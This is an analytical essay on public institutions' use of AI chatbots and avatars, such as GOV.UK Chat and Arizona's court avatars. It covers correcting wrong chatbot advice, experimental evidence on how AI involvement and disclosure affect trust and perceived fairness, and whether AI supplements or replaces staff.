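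The law does little to make public institutions tell people when an AI has given them wrong advice. In the EU and Britain, an organisation that leaks personal data must tell the people affected if the leak puts them at high risk, but it has no such duty when it misinforms them. In the United States, people can ask a federal agency to correct information under the Information Quality Act of 2000, but the guidelines under that law exclude correspondence with individuals, so an agency could argue that a chatbot's reply counts as correspondence. Courts have also generally refused to enforce the law, and it provides for correcting information but not for finding people who have relied on it.

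Tracing would begin with a precise description of the error. GOV.UK Chat, for example, wrongly said that giving a house to a sister incurs no capital gains tax. The agency would need to find out when the chatbot began to give that answer, so it needs past versions of the prompt and pages. It would then search the logs for questions with a similar meaning, since people will have written "brother", "flat" or "transfer the deeds". Austria's employment service searched this way for gender bias and flagged about 5,000 of 140,000 questions. If a search of GOV.UK Chat's first 15,000 questions flagged the same share, staff would have about 540 conversations to read. At five minutes each, that would take 45 hours, or a little over a week for one person.

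Reaching people who were given a wrong answer is harder than finding the conversations. Britain is better placed than New York was, because people sign in to the GOV.UK app and the agency could show a correction there if it had kept a link between the conversation and the account. An anonymous service like America.gov could give each conversation a number that the user could enter later to check whether the answer still stands. It could also offer to email the user if the answer turns out to be wrong, storing only the email address beside that number. Most people would decline or forget, but someone making a major decision, such as giving away a house, might not.

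The notice would have to arrive in time to be useful. In Britain, a person who gives away a second home generally has 60 days to report the gain and pay the tax. A correction within that period saves the giver a penalty, and one before the transfer can save them the whole tax bill. A notice that arrives after three months mostly helps with a complaint. The notice should quote the wrong answer, state the right rule, and name an official who can help the person undo what they did.

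Institutions have a reason not to issue correction notices, since each one invites a claim. The German judges in the beauty clinic case treated the clinic's success in correcting its chatbot as evidence that it had controlled the answers all along. Lawmakers can reduce the fear of claims. In England and Wales, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology or an offer of redress does not in itself amount to an admission of negligence, and a legislature could extend the same protection to correction notices. It could also make the notices compulsory above some level of likely harm, as data protection law does for data leaks, because an agency given the choice will usually find it cheaper to keep quiet.

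## Does an AI voice change public trust in the institution?

A notice that corrects a chatbot's answer also tells people that the institution was wrong, and officials may worry that they will lose public trust as a result. The best test of how an official chatbot affects trust would compare people who asked a public body's chatbot with people who asked its staff, but nobody seems to have published one. The nearest evidence comes from studies of imaginary AI judges, AI-edited official letters and health messages with an AI label. In these studies, AI usually changes ratings of trust and fairness by half a point or less on a seven-point scale, and sometimes it raises them.

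### Trust, satisfaction and legitimacy

Satisfaction is a person's judgment of one encounter. Trust is the expectation that an institution will be competent and honest when the person cannot check. Legitimacy is the belief that the institution has a right to people's obedience, even when they dislike what it decides. The New York restaurant owner would probably have been satisfied when the chatbot said she could keep some of the tips. She would have trusted the city less after the waiter claimed them back, but she might still have accepted its right to inspect her kitchen.

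On one account of legitimacy, people accept an authority because it delivers safety, services and correct decisions. The American psychologist Tom Tyler gave more weight to fair treatment. In the 1980s he interviewed more than 1,500 Chicago residents about the police and courts for *Why People Obey the Law*. People who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate and to obey the law, largely regardless of whether the outcome favored them. Fair treatment, which psychologists call procedural justice, meant that they could tell their side to someone neutral and polite who seemed to take it seriously.

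If public trust depends mostly on results, an AI that answers quickly and clearly will strengthen the institution until people discover its mistakes, and they may never discover many of them. If fair treatment matters more, the effect depends on what people need from a listener. A chatbot lets them ask in their own words and gives reasons more patiently than a busy clerk, but it has no authority to reconsider anything and cannot take responsibility for what it tells them.

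### When the AI decides

Most of the experiments concern AI that decides cases, which official chatbots do not do. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked Americans to rate the fairness of imaginary proceedings in which a human or an algorithm decided on a consumer refund, bail or a criminal sentence. Human judges averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale and AI judges slightly below 4, according to Innovation Origins. A hearing raised the ratings of both. Participants considered an AI judge that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision to be as fair as a human judge who did neither.

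Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of people's preference for the human judge than doubts about whether the judge understood the person or let them speak. This fits poorly with the idea that people mainly want a human listener, and it suggests that the preference could weaken if people came to think that AI was more accurate.

The reasons given for a decision also matter a good deal. For *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Some letters carried an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated. The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. The table shows how much more or less fair people found each kind of letter than a signed letter without reasons, in points on a seven-point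 scale. The figures are model estimates adjusted for age, gender, education and parenthood.

| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| A statement that the authority applied the "applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| The criteria, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| The criteria, and why this applicant got this result | +0.82 | +0.64 |

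An automated letter with individual reasons scored well above a signed letter with none. An authority that wants people to find its decisions fair may therefore gain more from explaining them properly than from adding a signature. However, the statement about regulations in the second row improved the signed letter's score by about half as much as a real explanation did, even though it gives the applicant no information. Perceived fairness can therefore rise without any improvement in how the authority treats people.

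The same problem affects human oversight. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants. When a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, people found the process as fair as a purely human one, even if the review was minimal. The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. British ministers who defend AI summaries of asylum interviews stress that officials make the decisions. This evidence suggests many people would find that reassuring even if the officials had not read the transcripts carefully.

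#### Benefits first, risks later

People may also change their minds as they learn more. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked 1,198 people in Britain to read short descriptions of how the government handles tax, welfare and bail assessments. One version described human officials doing the work, and another described AI doing routine tasks and explained the benefits. Each remaining version described those benefits and one risk: the government could become dependent on the AI, people could struggle to challenge it, or nobody could see how it worked.

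Trust in government averaged 3.21 out of 7 among people who read about human officials and 3.71 among those who read about AI and its benefits. But the feeling of losing control over government decisions also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5, and to about 5.4 when the text mentioned a risk. Trust fell below the level for human officials when the text mentioned any of the three risks, and between 66% and 71% of those readers wanted the state to use less AI. The researchers call this pattern "failure by success" because early gains lead to wider use, which makes the risks more visible.

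The experiment measured how people react to one-sided descriptions, which is weaker evidence about how they react to AI itself. The text about human officials described how they work now, with no promise of improvement, so some of the gain in trust may come from the promise of a better service, whoever provides it. No version described the risks of human officials, who can also be slow, opaque and hard to challenge.

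### When the AI explains

There is less evidence on AI that explains or rephrases, but it is more favourable. Zhang and Nie (2025), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, took 20 real exchanges from a Chinese message board where people write to local officials, and had GPT-4o rewrite the officials' replies. Then 220 citizens each rated three original replies and three rewritten ones, apparently without knowing which were which. On five-point scales, the rewritten replies scored about 0.27 higher for their contribution to trust in government, 0.24 higher for making people feel heard and 0.34 higher for politeness, but only 0.10 higher for clarity. Nearly nine in ten of the raters had a university degree and almost three-quarters were 35 or younger, so their ratings are a poor guide to how the people who find official letters hardest to read would respond.

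The rewriting instructions also carry a risk, because they told the model to reassure people, where appropriate, by outlining the steps officials were taking. If the original reply mentioned no such steps, the reassuring sentence is a hallucination, but it would probably still make the reader feel heard.

People may act on such text as well as prefer it. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) reports that members of the public were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers when they did not know who had written it. A repeat of the experiment in the same paper gave the same result. The model's advice was shorter, averaging 124 words against the lawyers' 170, but harder to read by a standard formula. The advice carried no official branding, so the text alone accounts for the preference. Willingness to act is the measure closest to reliance, and it can be just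 as high when the advice is wrong.

AI spokespeople are a different case, because the institution has decided the words and only the face and voice are artificial. Fortune reported that the Arizona Supreme Court's officials want its avatars to promote trust and confidence in the courts, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do. In *Do the Audio and Video from Public Hearings Impact High Court Legitimacy?*, Stone and Ziegler (2026) gave people short excerpts from real American and British cases. They found no evidence that text, audio or video made a difference to how legitimate people thought the court was. The voices were human, but the result suggests that putting a ruling on video will not by itself make a court seem more legitimate.

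Arizona's court could reply that its viewers would never have read the text. Participants in an experiment pay attention to whatever researchers show them, so comparing formats cannot show the value of reaching more people. The realism of the face may also matter. In an experiment on science communication with 491 people, *Balancing realism and trustworthiness* (Baake, Schmitt and Metag) found that people trusted more realistic avatars more. Better animation would then make a spokesperson more convincing without making the script more accurate.

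### Telling people that AI wrote the text

The polished replies in China probably benefited from readers not knowing that AI was involved. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, studied people who disclose using AI across a range of jobs and tasks, and conclude that disclosure erodes trust in them. Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the effect of disclosure on trust in a public body. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four real health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. Different groups saw a label saying that AI had generated the messages, a label saying that AI had edited them, a denial that the CDC had used AI, or no label. A final group saw no label but then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI and had chosen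 not to disclose it.

An AI label beside the message lowered its credibility by 0.18 on a seven-point scale. The effect was about the same whether the label said "generated" or "edited", so an agency may get little credit for using AI only to edit. People who learned of the AI afterwards rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower than those who had seen a label from the start. Because they learned of the AI and its concealment at the same time, the design cannot separate the effects of the two.

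The label also slightly reduced how much people learned. The researchers describe the loss as 17% less information, but this seems to overstate it. In their statistical model, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 17%. People answered about 79% of the questions correctly overall, so odds 17% lower would mean roughly 76%, or about a quarter of a question fewer out of eight.

These results matter more for letters, summaries and news releases than for chatbots, which people already know to be AI. An agency that uses the EU's labelling exception for texts a person has reviewed avoids a small loss of credibility, but risks a larger one if a newspaper later reports the missing label as concealment. The Home Office took a similar risk when it didn't specifically tell asylum seekers about its AI summaries.

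### What GOV.UK Chat's satisfaction survey can show

The best-known survey of people who have used an official chatbot followed the British app pilot of GOV.UK Chat. Government Digital Service reported that 73% of respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it. The agency analysed 45 responses, and the percentages match 33 and 29 people. Because the sample is so small, the true figures could be anywhere from about 59% to 84% for usefulness and from about 50% to 77% for satisfaction. The agency had given 641 people access, so about 7% of them answered, and they may not resemble the rest.

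Even a survey of thousands would not show that the answers were right, because people usually cannot tell a confident mistake from a correct answer. The pensioner who asked about the heating payment had good reason to click "satisfied", and would not receive the bill until months after the survey.

Satisfaction also depends on things unrelated to accuracy, such as speed, which raised it in the agency's own test. The agency's figures over time also suggest that satisfaction does not closely follow accuracy. In its first test with users, in 2023, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Both figures have hardly moved since then, although the chatbot has become much more accurate. This is weak evidence, because the users and the product have changed and people now expect more of AI. Experts have graded samples of the answers, so the agency could test the link directly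 by asking the people who received those answers how satisfied they were and checking whether the ones with wrong answers were less satisfied.

### What the crown does to a wrong answer

The GOV.UK brand makes people more confident in the chatbot, sometimes too confident. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that when designers tested different logos and styles with users, the crown logo signalled that the tool was trustworthy. In past tests, some users had overestimated its accuracy because of the connection to GOV.UK. Some thought the answers could not be wrong because the information came from the government. Others assumed that an error could only result from their own badly worded question, or that they would notice any mistake.

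A crown logo on a chatbot increases the number of people who act on its answers, including the inaccurate ones. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 answers are inaccurate. If 30% of users act without checking, the chatbot misleads 30 people. If the crown raises that share to 60%, the chatbot misleads 60. The crown also encourages people to use the other 900 answers, and gives them the useful and accurate information that they have reached the government and not a fraudster. But it only identifies the source of an answer, and people take it as a sign that the answer is right.

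The agency first put a warning on the start page, then tried a separate page before the chat, but neither worked well enough. It then put the warnings into the conversation as timed messages and made users choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. That was a large improvement, although the agency had asked the question differently before.

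The designers also made the web version of GOV.UK Chat look different from the rest of GOV.UK, with an avatar, an emoji and the word "experimental". For the app, they removed the avatar from the chatbot's messages and matched the design more closely to the new GOV.UK brand. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that users found the chatbot more capable than they expected a government service to be, and that the designers were trying not to overstate what it can do. The post gives no new figure for how many people understand the risk.

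In a comment on the 2024 post, Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council asked why the government would use a tool that could undermine credibility it had spent years building. Kuba Bartwicki, the lead designer, answered that accuracy had improved consistently and that testing in the open would expose the remaining faults. Dixon's concern about credibility is reasonable. GOV.UK earned its reputation with pages that officials write and check, and the chatbot draws on that reputation for answers that nobody has checked. If people start to doubt GOV.UK because of the chatbot, they may doubt the reliable pages too.

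### Wider access or a missing person

Some people would object to an official AI, and others would welcome one, regardless of its effect on trust in the institution. The case in favour starts from the fact that official explanations reach few people. Ash and colleagues point out that judges answer to the public less directly than legislators do, and make up for it by publishing their reasons. Published reasons do little to make up for it if most people cannot understand them. An AI summary at a school reading level gives more people a justification they can assess, and Chief Justice Timmer defends Arizona's videos on similar grounds.

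For many people seeking advice from government, the real alternative to a chatbot is a long wait on a helpline. Critics tend to compare chatbots with a well-informed official who has time to talk, but when Canada's auditors called the tax agency, they waited and usually got wrong answers. A chatbot is available at midnight and doesn't get impatient, and some GOV.UK Chat users said it had saved them a call to a department.

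The case against an AI voice is that a person can tell a chatbot why a rule is unfair in their case, but no official hears it. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that a court's procedure gives the person affected a special part in the decision by letting them present evidence and arguments. Jeremy Waldron, also a legal philosopher, sees such procedures as a form of respect because they treat people as having their own view of how the law applies to them. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, therefore tie the right to an explanation of AI in court to the ability to contest it. On this view, even a clear explanation is incomplete if nobody can argue with it.

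*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that using an AI to evaluate job applicants is unjust if they cannot correct its mistakes or if disabled people had no say in its development, even when it recommends each group at the same rate. Justice requires both a fair procedure and fair results, so a transparent, friendly procedure does not excuse results that keep harming the same group.

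Fuller and Waldron were writing about decisions, and their objection has much less force for simple information. Someone who wants to know when the city collects the rubbish has no argument to present and loses nothing by asking a machine. The pensioner loses more, because an official might have asked about other income, and a claimant who has just lost a benefit loses more still. Clerks often can't change the outcome either, but they can notice that something has gone wrong and pass the case to someone who can.

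The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the AI adds to the staff or replaces them. Some GOV.UK Chat users wanted an adviser who could see their personal details, and the agency is working on a way to transfer people to the right department within the same conversation. If that works, people with simple questions will get quick answers and the rest may reach a person sooner. But departments would need enough staff to take those conversations, and if the chatbot handles as many calls as officials hope, a government short of money will be tempted to cut the staff who used to answer them.
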